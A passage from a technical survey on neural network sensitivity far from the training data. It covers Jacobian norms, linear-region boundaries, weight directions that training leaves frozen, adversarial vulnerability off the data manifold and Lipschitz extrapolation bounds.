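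*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax function's Lipschitz constant is ½, so the probabilities are at most half as sensitive as the raw scores. The softmax can also reduce sensitivity to almost zero.

### Why the wider grid had to agree

The networks appear to have no biases, which would explain why the maximum is identical on the wider grid. Khromov and Singh describe their fully connected networks this way, as do Novak and colleagues. In a bias-free ReLU network, the Jacobian of the raw scores stays the same along any ray outward from the origin. Every point on the wider grid therefore shares its Jacobian with a point in the original square, and the two maxima have to match, apart from the effect of small gaps between grid points. This explanation is inferred from the model descriptions. It would hold for any weights, trained or random, so the identical maximum isn't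 evidence that training keeps sensitivity from rising with distance.

The figure of 144.2 therefore applies to the whole plane. But the task is easier than it looks, because in two dimensions the Jacobian of such a network depends only on an angle. The 45 training points surround the origin, with one every 8 degrees on average, so hardly any direction is far from a training example. By contrast, MNIST images have 784 pixels, and even with 60,000 training images, almost all directions in that space have no training image nearby.

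The noise test on MNIST1D is more informative because noise changes the direction of an input, although those networks had no biases either. As the noise gets stronger, the direction of the noisy input approaches that of the noise alone, until more noise hardly changes the Jacobian. With strong noise, the test therefore compares the training directions with random ones in 40 dimensions. The maxima differed little.

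The random ellipses of Novak and colleagues also compare directions, since they keep the length of the input close to that of a real image. If the ellipses were ten times as large, the raw scores would be ten times as large with the same slope. In most directions, though, the network would be more confident and its probabilities would change less with the input, so sensitivity measured on the probabilities would fall with distance.

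### Noise images and networks with biases

In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) measured how sensitive the raw scores are to the input in networks with biases. They trained convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10, including versions with up to 20% random labels. They took the root mean square of the Jacobian norm over training images, unseen test images and random noise far from any real image.

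The norm remained bounded on the noise, as it must for a ReLU network, which has only finitely many slopes. The norms on noise and on real images changed with network width in much the same way, and both peaked near the width at which the network could just fit its training set. This suggests that a network that is unusually steep at its data tends to be steep far away as well, but it doesn't show where the network is steeper.

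*Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (Agarwala, Dees and Lowman, 2022) makes a direct comparison using autoencoders, networks that compress their input to a few numbers and then rebuild the input from them. Agarwala and colleagues trained autoencoders with biases on MNIST, compressing each image to between 2 and 19 numbers, and then evaluated them on ten sets of 70,000 images with random pixels.

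An autoencoder has as many outputs as inputs, so its Jacobian is square and has eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is 1, a small change to the input in the corresponding direction produces an equal change in the output. On the training images, the eigenvalues that could differ from zero had an average size near 1, as one would hope for a network that reproduces its input. On the random images, the average varied much more between autoencoders, and in those with larger compressed codes it was lower than on the training images. The eigenvalues were also more spread out, on a logarithmic scale, on every random set than on the training set.

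These networks were therefore more erratic on unfamiliar inputs but not steeper on average. However, eigenvalues are an imperfect guide to Lipschitz constants. A matrix with rows (0, 100) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues, yet it stretches one direction by a factor of 100. The average eigenvalue can therefore be lower away from the data even if the Lipschitz constant is higher there.

Saturation of the autoencoders' final tanh layer may also explain part of the fall in eigenvalues, much like the effect of confidence on a softmax. Agarwala and colleagues found the lowest average eigenvalues on the brightest images, which are longer vectors. An image with 87% of its 784 pixels white has a length of about 26, compared with about 10 when 13% are white. Longer inputs tend to produce larger values before the final layer's tanh, where tanh is flatter.

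### How training moves the boundaries between linear regions

Novak and colleagues also counted how often hidden units switched on or off as the input moved around each loop. Each switch marks a boundary between linear regions, and these boundaries were sparser near the training images. The count doesn't involve the softmax, so confidence can't fully explain the difference between inputs near the data and inputs away from it.

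They also mapped the boundaries of a 15-layer network's last hidden layer on the plane through three training images. Training made the distribution of boundaries very uneven and left the three images in areas with few of them.

The density of boundaries measures how often the slope changes along a path, which is different from how large the slope is. A nearly flat function can have thousands of kinks, and a straight line of slope 1,000 has none. The density is therefore a better guide to how far a local slope can be trusted than to its size.

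Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked this density during training. Around each training image, test image or random point, they took 50 nearby points by stepping forwards and backwards, usually by 0.005, along 25 random perpendicular directions. In each layer, they counted the units that were on at some of these points and off at others, because the boundary of such a unit passes through the neighbourhood.

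In most of their experiments, the count fell, then rose until the network fitted its training set, and much later fell again. For a small MNIST network trained on 1,000 images, the final fall began after about 10,000 training steps, around the time the network became more resistant to adversarial examples.

The count fell around random points too, so the boundaries had not simply moved from the data into empty space. Humayun and colleagues computed the boundaries' exact positions on slices through three training images and found that they had collected around the decision boundary, where the slope was also highest. This agrees with Khromov and Singh's result on a two-dimensional task. In these classifiers, sensitivity is high where the answer changes, which may be near a training example or far from one. This suggests that distance from the training data is the wrong thing to look at first.

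Humayun and colleagues do not know why the boundaries move so late in training. The effect depends on the architecture. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using averages over a batch of examples, draws region boundaries towards the training data. Adding it to a convolutional network weakened the late movement. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on all of ImageNet, the number of boundaries near the data kept rising throughout training. Many standard image classifiers use batch normalisation, so their boundaries may not be sparse around the training data.

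The density does fall with distance from the origin. When Humayun and colleagues moved a neighbourhood from the origin to the point whose coordinates are all 10, the count fell for every neighbourhood size they tried. In a bias-free network, this happens because all boundaries extend outward from the origin, so at ten times the distance the same boundaries are spread over a space ten times as wide. The function therefore has fewer kinks in a neighbourhood of the same size, although its slope is no smaller.

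*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats the late fall as a drop in a formally defined density of linear regions around the data, and derives a limit on this density that depends on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. In experiments, more weight decay usually gave a lower density. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) measures how boundaries move for each class separately and compares the results with an exact calculation for networks with random Gaussian weights. This comparison helps separate the effect of training from the pattern present before training. The calculation does not cover trained weights, so the evidence about trained networks is still experimental.

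### Transformers and language models

There is much less evidence on transformers, and most of it concerns a single component or inputs similar to the training data. Khromov and Singh computed Jacobian norms for a vision transformer at 50,000 ImageNet training images. For smaller vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, they also included a million blends of images and took the results as further support for using the maximum at the training examples. Gamba and colleagues measured small translation models, but only at training sentences, and differentiated the training loss rather than the model's outputs.

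For language models, the closest result comes from Humayun and colleagues, who trained a 12-layer GPT-type model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. Because its GELU units have no sharp kinks, they counted the units whose input changed sign near a given point. Around the data, this count began its late fall before test accuracy peaked and kept falling as the model became more robust. On a plane through three samples in token-embedding space, there were visibly fewer sign changes right around the samples late in training than before. A small transformer trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) also showed the late fall. These results suggest that the pattern isn't limited to image classifiers, but sign changes, like kinks in a ReLU network, don't measure the size of the slope.

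*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* applies small changes to the attention scores of two larger models, GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, on 100 prompts from each of two sets of test questions. On one of the sets, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3, just below the theoretical limit of 0.5. The softmax inside attention therefore reaches nearly its full sensitivity on ordinary text. Unfamiliar text can't make it much more sensitive, though the rest of the model could still respond more strongly.

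Luo and colleagues call controlling the Lipschitz constant of transformers an open problem. They describe a recent training penalty by Yudin and colleagues that is meant to make attention less sensitive by lowering the norm of the softmax Jacobian in attention layers.

No published study seems to compare a complete large language model's Jacobian on familiar and unfamiliar text. Such a study would need to use the model's raw scores, or compare texts on which the model is equally confident. Otherwise, a model that is less sure of the next word in unfamiliar text would look more sensitive there, even if its raw scores changed no faster with the input.

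## Directions in which the training data never vary

The measurements so far compared sensitivity at different inputs, but a network's sensitivity also depends on the direction in which the input changes. As the turning-arm example showed, a network can be steep at its training examples in a direction in which the data never vary, without any effect on its predictions for those examples. The Jacobian norm covers changes in every direction, so the maxima that Khromov and Singh computed at training images already include any such steepness.

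### Why gradient descent leaves some weights alone

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x), where wᵢ is the weight vector of unit i. Let gⱼ be the derivative of the loss L with respect to the network's output at training example xⱼ. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂wᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ uᵢ 1[wᵢ·xⱼ > 0] xⱼ

where 1[…] equals 1 if unit i is on at xⱼ and 0 otherwise. Everything in front of xⱼ is a single number, so the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If a direction v is at right angles to every training input, then v·∂L/∂wᵢ = 0, and no step of gradient descent changes v·wᵢ. That part of the weight vector keeps its random starting value.

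The result also holds for the first layer of a deep fully connected network, because extra layers change only the number that multiplies xⱼ. It holds with random batches and momentum too, because they only add up gradients of the same form. It can fail with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales each coordinate separately. If every input is a multiple of (2, 1), every gradient is too, but Adam's first step is roughly a multiple of (1, 1).

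Training leaves the weights along a direction unchanged only if the direction is at right angles to the inputs, which is a slightly stronger condition than the data not varying in it. If every input had the same height of 0.5, the height would act as an extra bias and training would change the weights on it.

### A network with three units

Suppose the training data lie on the horizontal axis, with a target of 2 at (1, 0) and −2 at (−1, 0), and the starting network is

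f(x, y) = max(0, 0.5x + 0.7y) + max(0, 0.3x − 0.2y) − max(0, −0.4x + 0.9y)

Gradient descent with squared error changes only the weights inside the brackets. At (1, 0) the first two units are on and the output is 0.8. Both units get the same gradient, so each horizontal weight rises by 0.6 and the output reaches 2. At (−1, 0) only the third unit is on, and its horizontal weight goes from −0.4 to −2. The trained network is

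f(x, y) = max(0, 1.1x + 0.7y) + max(0, 0.9x − 0.2y) − max(0, −2x + 0.9y)

| Training example | Slope along the axis, before | after | Slope across the axis, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.4 | 2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

If the starting vertical weights had been a hundred times larger, the slopes across the axis would be 50 and −90, but the predictions on the axis would be exactly the same at every stage of training. This steepness comes from the random starting weights, and training does not remove it.

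The slope across the axis stays exactly constant only because the output weights are fixed. If training also changed the output weights or later layers, it would rescale the contributions of the frozen weights.

### How steep the frozen directions are

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated the size of this leftover slope. Their network has d inputs, m hidden ReLU units and no biases. Each first-layer weight starts as a Gaussian random number with variance 1/d, and the output weights are fixed at ±1/√m. The training data can be any number of points in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused. Consider any point of the subspace at which k units are on. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the input gradient at right angles to the subspace has a norm of at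 least

√(kℓ / (2md))

The reason is the frozen component of each unit's weights, ℓ Gaussian numbers that training does not change. Perpendicular to the subspace, the gradient is the sum of these components over the k active units, each multiplied by ±1/√m. The expected squared norm of this sum is kℓ/(md), and the theorem guarantees at least half of that value.

In one experiment, Melamed and colleagues reduced MNIST to 32 of its 784 dimensions, so ℓ = 752. If half the units are on, the formula gives a slope of 0.49, and their matching upper bound is exactly twice that. If the network's output is 3 and the slope of 0.49 holds, a step of about 6 brings the output to zero and changes the predicted class. That step is short compared with the input, which has a length of about 28 when pixel values are around 1.

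The slope may change farther from the data, though. In the three-unit network, moving down from (1, 0) lowers the output only until the first unit switches off at a height of −1.57. After that the output rises, and it never falls below 1.2.

A second theorem gives a step that does change the class. Apart from its sign, the step's direction is the same for every point in the subspace. But the proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which Melamed and colleagues call a technical limitation of their proof. In the MNIST example, this condition allows at most three hidden units. Even then, for an output of 3 with one active unit opposing it, the bound on the step's length is about 104, nearly four times the length of the input. The theorem is informative only when the number of dimensions is very large.

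Their experiments are better evidence about networks of ordinary size. They trained all layers of two-layer and five-layer networks, with biases, on seven points along a diagonal line. For both networks, the decision boundary passed close to the points, on either side of the line.

The calculation also suggests two remedies. One is to use smaller starting weights, because the leftover slope is proportional to their spread. The other is weight decay, which multiplies the frozen part by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Fitting the data never increases the frozen part again. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, it halves about every 6,900 steps.

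Both remedies moved the boundary away from the seven points. In a three-layer network trained on the reduced MNIST images, smaller first-layer starting weights made the network more robust to adversarial steps off the subspace but had almost no effect on its robustness to steps within it.

### Longer training, and clusters that sit slightly apart

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this effect comes from large initial weights and from stopping training early. With the logistic loss, the weights can grow forever, and their direction approaches that of a solution in which every weight vector is a combination of training inputs. The part of the weights that training leaves unchanged keeps its size while the rest grows, so its share of the total shrinks to zero.

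That is correct as a limit, but Melamed and colleagues point out that training effectively stops long before reaching it. Once the network classifies every training example correctly with a margin of log²(d), which is about 44 for d = 784, the loss gradient is below 10⁻¹⁹. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights still matter in practice.

They propose a different cause that still applies in the limit. Suppose the data form clusters, each with its own small random shift off the subspace. The data hardly vary in these extra directions within a cluster, but the shift helps identify the cluster and therefore its label. A network learns to use the shift, so a small step in the same direction can change the predicted class. In simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly, which is consistent with the steepness coming from the data.

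Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks to tell dogs from churches at three image sizes. Going from 64 to 320 pixels a side multiplied the number of input values by 25, while the estimated number of dimensions in which the images vary rose only from 29 to 31. The networks trained on larger images were easier to fool. However, the test limited how much each pixel value could change, and the same limit on 25 times as many values allows a step five times as long. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks trained on larger images had steeper gradients.

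Their MNIST test avoids this problem by measuring the ordinary length of the step. Adding a plain grey border to the digits shortened the step needed to fool a convolutional network, until the effect levelled off.

### Directions in which the data vary only a little

Real data seldom have many directions with no variation at all. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, and the other 2,856 account for the remaining 5%. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over the image, so the gradient for a filter is a combination of image patches. A 3 × 3 colour patch has only 27 numbers, and natural photographs probably vary in all 27 directions, so the exact freezing argument may not apply to any direction in such a filter.

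Slow learning can have nearly the same effect. In a linear model trained with squared error, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's error along a principal direction by 1 − ηs², where η is the learning rate and the inputs have mean zero and variance s² in that direction. The table shows how much of the starting error remains when η = 0.1.

| Variance of the data | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
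|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a variance of 0.0001, the weight has barely changed after 10,000 steps. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) analysed this slow convergence for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. In their experiments, classifiers became considerably more robust with much longer training, and also with second-order methods, which correct for differences in variance. Neither would help where the variance is exactly zero, because the gradient in that direction is then zero too.

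### What the starting weights decide far from the data

In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) looked at all the weights of a network together. Their training Jacobian, unlike the input–output Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small differences in the starting weights.

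"Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian" describes a network with 64 hidden units trained on small images of handwritten digits. The training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights. Of its 4,810 singular values, about 3,000 were extremely close to 1, and the corresponding directions were nearly the same before and after training. A difference in the starting weights along one of these directions therefore came through training almost unchanged.

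Belrose and Scherlis then shifted the trained weights in each direction. Shifts in the unchanged directions barely changed predictions for test digits. The same shifts clearly changed predictions for digits with inverted colours, and on white-noise images they changed predictions about as much as shifts in other directions did. When the training images were themselves white noise, very few singular values were close to 1. This suggests that the unchanged directions exist because real digits use only part of the input space, as expected from the freezing argument.

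Two networks can therefore agree on digits and disagree on noise because of differences left over from their random initializations. But the experiment measured how the output changes with the weights, not with the input, so it doesn't show that either network is steep. Belrose and Scherlis also found that most singular values were near 1 in a convolutional network with 61,706 weights, but they did not test the effect on its predictions. No comparable experiment exists for large models.

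The MNIST autoencoders described earlier behaved similarly. Agarwala and colleagues found that those with larger compressed codes turned random images into shapes resembling written characters, and that the shapes depended on the random seed.

### Alignment with the data can rise while the leftover stays

Other work finds that training aligns the Jacobian with the directions in which the data vary. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and measured the Jacobian of its output with respect to the activity of its hidden layers. During training, a relatively small number of the main directions of activity came to account for much of this Jacobian.

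Kang and colleagues explain this with the same derivation, applied to a hidden layer, even though it looks like the opposite of freezing. Gradient descent changes the next layer's weights by combinations of past activity, so the learned part of the Jacobian lies in those directions and the random starting part remains. The three-unit network shows both effects. The horizontal share of the squared gradient rises from 72% to 94% at (1, 0) and from 16% to 83% at (−1, 0), while the vertical slopes don't change. A measure of alignment doesn't distinguish shrinkage in the off-data part from growth in the rest.

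Measurements on input images show less alignment. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary face classifiers on synthetic faces from an image generator. They measured the component of the loss gradient along the surface of images the generator can produce, as a fraction of the gradient's length. The fractions were only slightly higher than for random vectors. For a random vector, the fraction is about √(k/d) when the surface has k dimensions and the full space has d, which gives 0.09 for k = 100 and d = 12,288.

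The two results are compatible, partly because they concern different layers and use different reference directions. Kang and colleagues used the main directions of activity over the whole dataset, while Peng and colleagues used the directions along a surface at a single point. The readings from the turning arm in the first section vary in both directions of the table, so only the weight on height is frozen. But at any one position, the surface has only one direction, along the circle. A gradient pointing outward from the circle is therefore aligned with the dataset but points off the surface. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when small steps off a curved surface can change a trained network's answer.

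Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) make the most direct comparison for image classifiers in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They used an autoencoder to estimate the surface around CIFAR-10 images, then changed the images by random steps of a fixed size, either along the surface or at right angles to it. ResNet18 classifiers trained with little or no regularisation were more sensitive to the steps off the surface. Both kinds of step started from the same images, so differences in confidence between images can't explain the gap. The result depends on how well the autoencoder captures the surface.

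Adding noise to the inputs during training can remove excess sensitivity in these directions. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) explain why for a bias-free ReLU network, where f(x) = Jx and J is the Jacobian at x. Any part of J that maps x to zero has no effect on the output at x, so that example provides no signal to remove it. Adding small random noise ε to x changes the output by Jε, which does depend on that part. For small noise, penalising the average squared change is equivalent to penalising the squared Frobenius norm of J.

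Lowering the network's slope along the surface where the training data lie reduces accuracy on those data, but lowering it off the surface does not. A slope penalty that treats all directions alike should therefore reduce the slope off the surface first. Srinivas and colleagues found this pattern with several kinds of robust training. As they strengthened the penalty, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily and soon dropped below sensitivity along it, which at first hardly changed. With still stronger penalties, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

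## Why behaviour on the training data gives no bound by itself

The frozen weights in the previous section belonged to units that were on at some training examples. A ReLU network can also contain units that are off at every training example, and these can make the network arbitrarily steep elsewhere. So even if we know the network's outputs and slopes at every training example, we can't derive an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant from these alone.

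### A unit that never switches on

Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, the target at each one is the input itself, and the trained network is

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + M·max(0, x − 2)

The first two units together output x. The third outputs zero for every input up to 2, so the network outputs exactly x on the training data, with slope 1 and zero loss, whatever M is. The slope beyond 2 is 1 + M, so the output at x = 3 is 3 if M = 0 and 1,003 if M = 1,000.

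The training data can't correct M, because the gradient of the loss with respect to M is a weighted sum of the values max(0, xⱼ − 2) over the training examples xⱼ, all of which are zero. The gradients for the unit's incoming weight and bias are also zero. This would be true even if the other two units fitted the data badly and the loss were large.

Only the starting weights and weight decay then determine M. The third unit can be written as u·max(0, wx + b), which gives M = uw. If weight decay shrinks u, w and b by the same factor at each step, the kink stays at 2 and M shrinks by the square of that factor. With the earlier settings (η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005), M halves about every 3,500 steps. If the decay doesn't apply to biases, the kink also moves outward.

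Steinwart (2019), in *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations*, worked out how often such units occur at the start of training in a network with one input and one hidden layer. The table gives the share of units that are off across the whole data range, calculated from his results for Gaussian starting weights.

| Starting biases | Data from 0 to 1 | Data from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | 50% | 0% |
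| The same small positive number | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian, with the same spread as the weights | 37.5% | 25% |

In the first case, with zero biases and data between 0 and 1, half the units are inactive on all the data, and initially only these units are active on negative inputs. Under a common scheme for choosing starting weights, their combined slope there is random, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and plain gradient descent never changes it. So inactive units are common, but ordinary starting weights give them a slope far below M = 1,000.

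A unit can also switch off partway through training, after its weights have grown. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) explains that such a unit is hard to reactivate because its incoming weights receive zero gradient. Changes in earlier layers may still switch it back on, but this can't happen to a unit in the first layer.

Removing a unit that has stopped responding to the training data can change how the network extrapolates. In the network above with M = 1,000, removing the third unit changes the prediction at x = 3 from 1,003 to 3. Loukas and colleagues argue that removing such units does no harm because they no longer affect the output, which is correct at the training examples but not at x = 3.

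A network can be steep off the data without any inactive units, too. Since

M·max(0, x − 2) = M(x − 2) + M·max(0, 2 − x)

another network computes the same function f with a unit that is on at every training example and switches off at 2. The large slopes cancel on the data, and the cancellation ends where the unit switches off.

### The general claim and its premises

*Position* (McCormick, 2026) proves a general version. The proof assumes that the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, and that adding a smooth local bump to any function in the class under consideration gives another function in the class. Then for any function f in the class and any open set that doesn't touch the surface, some other function g in the class equals f on the whole surface but differs from it somewhere in the open set.

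To prove this, choose a ball of radius r inside the open set and a smooth bump φ that is zero outside the ball and 1 at some point in it. Let g = f + cφ for any nonzero c. The bump is zero on and around the data, so f and g have the same values and slopes there. Within the ball, g − f changes from 0 to c, so its slope must reach at least |c|/r, and c can be as large as we like.

The proof doesn't depend on the surface being thin, so it also holds for data that fill a region, as long as the open set lies outside that region. More data from the same source don't help, because the two functions agree at every input the source can produce.

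The most important premise is that the model is flexible. A straight line can't contain a bump, and two exact examples determine its slope everywhere. ReLU networks can't form perfectly smooth bumps, but with one input, three spare units can form a tent of height c and half-width r, whose sides have slopes c/r and −c/r. Any bound away from the data must therefore depend on something besides the fit, such as the weights or the training process that produced them. Similarly, Loukas and colleagues know of no way to bound the slope in regions without training data except through loose product bounds or strong added assumptions, such as their own condition on combined activation patterns, which the next section covers.

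The argument so far covers only the functions that the data rule out, but training tends to avoid others as well. Xu and colleagues point out that a network's capacity seems to let it behave arbitrarily outside the training distribution, but that gradient descent constrains it.

A simulation by McCormick gives some idea of how much models that fit the same data can differ away from it in practice. The target was sin(x₁) + 0.1x₂ plus noise, and x₂, one of 20 inputs, was nearly a copy of x₁. McCormick trained ten ReLU networks, eight random forests and four boosted-tree models on the same 2,000 examples. All had a mean squared error of about 0.003 to 0.005 on test data, where noise alone accounts for 0.0025. When x₂ moved from −3 to 3 while the other inputs stayed fixed, a change that never occurred in the training data, the models' predictions diverged markedly. However, some of that spread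 comes from mixing three kinds of model. At ordinary test points, the networks' slopes varied less between random seeds than the tree models' slopes did.

### A function no steeper than the data always exists

The data do set a lower limit on steepness. If two examples differ by 1 in output and by 1 in input, any function that fits both has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. Call the largest such ratio over all pairs of examples the data's own constant, L. In 1934 E. J. McShane and Hassler Whitney showed that for a single output, some function fits every example and has constant L over the entire input space. McShane's formula for one is

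F(x) = min over n of [yₙ + L‖x − xₙ‖]

Each term is a cone that rises from one example at slope L. The minimum of several functions with Lipschitz constant L also has Lipschitz constant L. The cone from example xₘ equals yₘ at xₘ, and no other cone is lower there because L is at least as large as every ratio between pairs, so F fits the data exactly. The maximum of the downward cones yₙ − L‖x − xₙ‖ is a second function with the same properties.

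Take the three examples (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 0). The ratios between pairs are 1, 0.5 and 0, so L = 1.

| x | Cone from (0, 0) | Cone from (1, 1) | Cone from (3, 0) | Upper function (minimum) | Lower function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 | −7 |

Every function that fits the data with constant L lies between the upper and lower functions. *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between them to measure how strongly the data constrain the function's value at a new point. At 0.5 the gap is zero, because rising from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 requires the full slope throughout. Beyond the last example, the gap grows by 2 for each unit of distance.

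When a function has several outputs, applying the formula to each one separately can raise the constant, by a factor of up to √10 with ten outputs. *Weak limits of quasiminimizing sequences* (2020) recalls Kirszbraun's theorem, which guarantees that some extension keeps exactly the same constant when both inputs and outputs use Euclidean distance.

An extension with constant L therefore always exists, but fitting the data doesn't guarantee that a network learns it. In the three-unit network, M = 0 gives an extension with a constant of 1, the same as the data's, while M = 1,000 gives one with a constant of 1,001, and both have zero loss. As a later section discusses, training may still favor smaller weights, but that preference is separate from fitting the data.

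One can build such an extension directly. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) takes the midpoint of the upper and lower functions, in a formula whose parameters are the examples and L. The formula works on raw data only if the data contain no noise. If noise alone makes the outputs of two examples 0.01 apart differ by 0.1, L must be at least 10, so with noisy data the method first averages over neighboring examples.

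### The network's slope and the target's slope

Anyone with access to a network's weights can work out, at least roughly, how steep the network is. The product bound always gives an upper limit, and in the three-unit network M can be read from the weights. The true function that the network is meant to learn has no weights, so we have to assume how steep it is away from the data.

A small Lipschitz constant guarantees that a network's predictions are stable, but they can still be inaccurate. If the roles in the example are swapped, the network is f(x) = x and the true function is g(x) = x + 1000·max(0, x − 2). The network fits every training example and provably has a Lipschitz constant of 1 over all inputs, but its error at x = 3 is 1,000.

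To bound the error, we need a constant for each function. If f has constant L_f, g has constant L_g and x₀ is a training example, then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x₀) − g(x₀)| + (L_f + L_g)‖x − x₀‖

because each function can move away from its value at x₀ by at most its own constant times the distance. With a training error of 0.1, constants of 1 and 2 and a distance of 3, the error is at most 9.1. Lowering L_f to zero would still leave 6.1.

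Statisticians who work with unsupported inputs explicitly assume a Lipschitz constant L for the target function. In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) estimate the effects of policies such as cutting everyone's pesticide exposure by 20%. Exposures to different pesticides tend to rise and fall together, so a policy that changes only some of them can create combinations that hardly anyone in the data has. For each such combination, Koo and colleagues take the average outcome at the nearest well-supported one and add and subtract L times the distance between them. They could narrow this interval to the McShane–Whitney limits by intersecting the intervals from all supported points, but they use only the nearest point to keep the statistical inference manageable.

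Data inside the supported region can inform the choice of L, but they can't be used to test how behaviour inside the region compares with behaviour outside it. Koo and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis over a range of values of L. They reanalyzed data on pesticide mixtures and high blood pressure in mothers, where lower exposure appeared protective under standard methods. That conclusion no longer held when they allowed for even modest variation in outcomes beyond the supported region.

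### Assuming that slopes outside stay within the range seen inside

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, propose an assumption that takes its numbers from the data. In every direction, the slope of the target outside the support must stay between the smallest and largest slopes that it has in that direction inside the support. If those limits are s_min and s_max, and x lies at distance r from a supported point x₀ in that direction, then

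g(x₀) + r·s_min ≤ g(x) ≤ g(x₀) + r·s_max

Suppose the target is 1 at the edge of the data, and its slopes inside the data range from 0.5 to 2. If the slopes stay in that range beyond the edge, the target 3 units out is between 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 and 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. A Lipschitz constant of 2 alone would give the wider interval from −5 to 7, because it also allows the target to decrease.

Each point in the support gives such an interval, and the final interval is the intersection of them all. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that it contains the value of every function that matches the target on the support and stays within the slope limits. In a bounded domain, such functions come arbitrarily close to both ends, so narrowing the interval requires a further assumption. The midpoint, 4.75 in the example, has the smallest worst-case error.

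Because the method sets a separate limit for each direction, it depends less on distance alone. If the target changes only with the first input, the interval has zero width however far the other inputs move. In simulations that satisfied the assumption, half the test points lay outside the support. Ranking points by distance to the nearest example kept the error low for only about half of them, while ranking them by interval width kept it low for about three quarters. But the assumption can't help with the height of the turning arm, because the data never vary in height and so contain no information about slopes in that direction.

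A sine curve observed from −π to π satisfies the assumption. Its slope takes every value from −1 to 1 within the data and stays in that range outside it. At x = 10 the interval runs from −6.86 to 6.86, which contains the true value, −0.54, but is too wide to be much use.

The function x² breaks the assumption. Between 0.25 and 1, its slope ranges from 0.5 to 2 and it equals 1 at the right-hand edge, as in the worked example. Three units past that edge, at x = 4, its value is 16, which is above the upper limit of 7. A function that equals x² up to 1 and then continues in a straight line with slope 2 satisfies the assumption and reaches 7 at x = 4. The two functions are identical between 0.25 and 1, so no amount of data from that interval can distinguish them.

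Pfister and Bühlmann also have a second-order version, which limits how fast the slope changes instead of the slope itself. For x² the second derivative is always 2, so both limits at x = 4 become

1 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 3²/2 = 16

The interval shrinks to the correct value, but it now excludes the straight continuation. For x³ at x = 4, the second-order version gives an interval from 16.75 to 37, but the true value is 64. The choice of order is therefore part of the assumption.

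They tested the first-order version on two real datasets, predicting the dry mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area and the age of an abalone from its measurements. They sorted the trees by crown area and the abalone by shell length, cut each dataset into eight parts, and predicted each part from the other seven. The prediction intervals were meant to contain 80% of the outcomes, but those from standard methods, including neural networks, contained fewer on some parts. The adjusted intervals avoided this but were somewhat too wide.

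Pfister and Bühlmann find this encouraging but call their condition "uncheckable". The test is also easier than true extrapolation, because six of the eight parts have data on both sides and only the first and last lie beyond the rest of the data.

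## Bounds from the activation patterns seen in training

Fitting the training data puts no upper limit on a network's slope elsewhere, so any such limit needs further information. In 2021, Loukas and colleagues used how fast the first-layer biases move during training, and which units are on at each training example, to bound the slope in some linear regions that contain no training examples. They meant this work to support what they call the Benevolent Training Hypothesis, the idea that one can tell from the way a network trains how complex a function it is learning.

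### The slope and the first-layer bias

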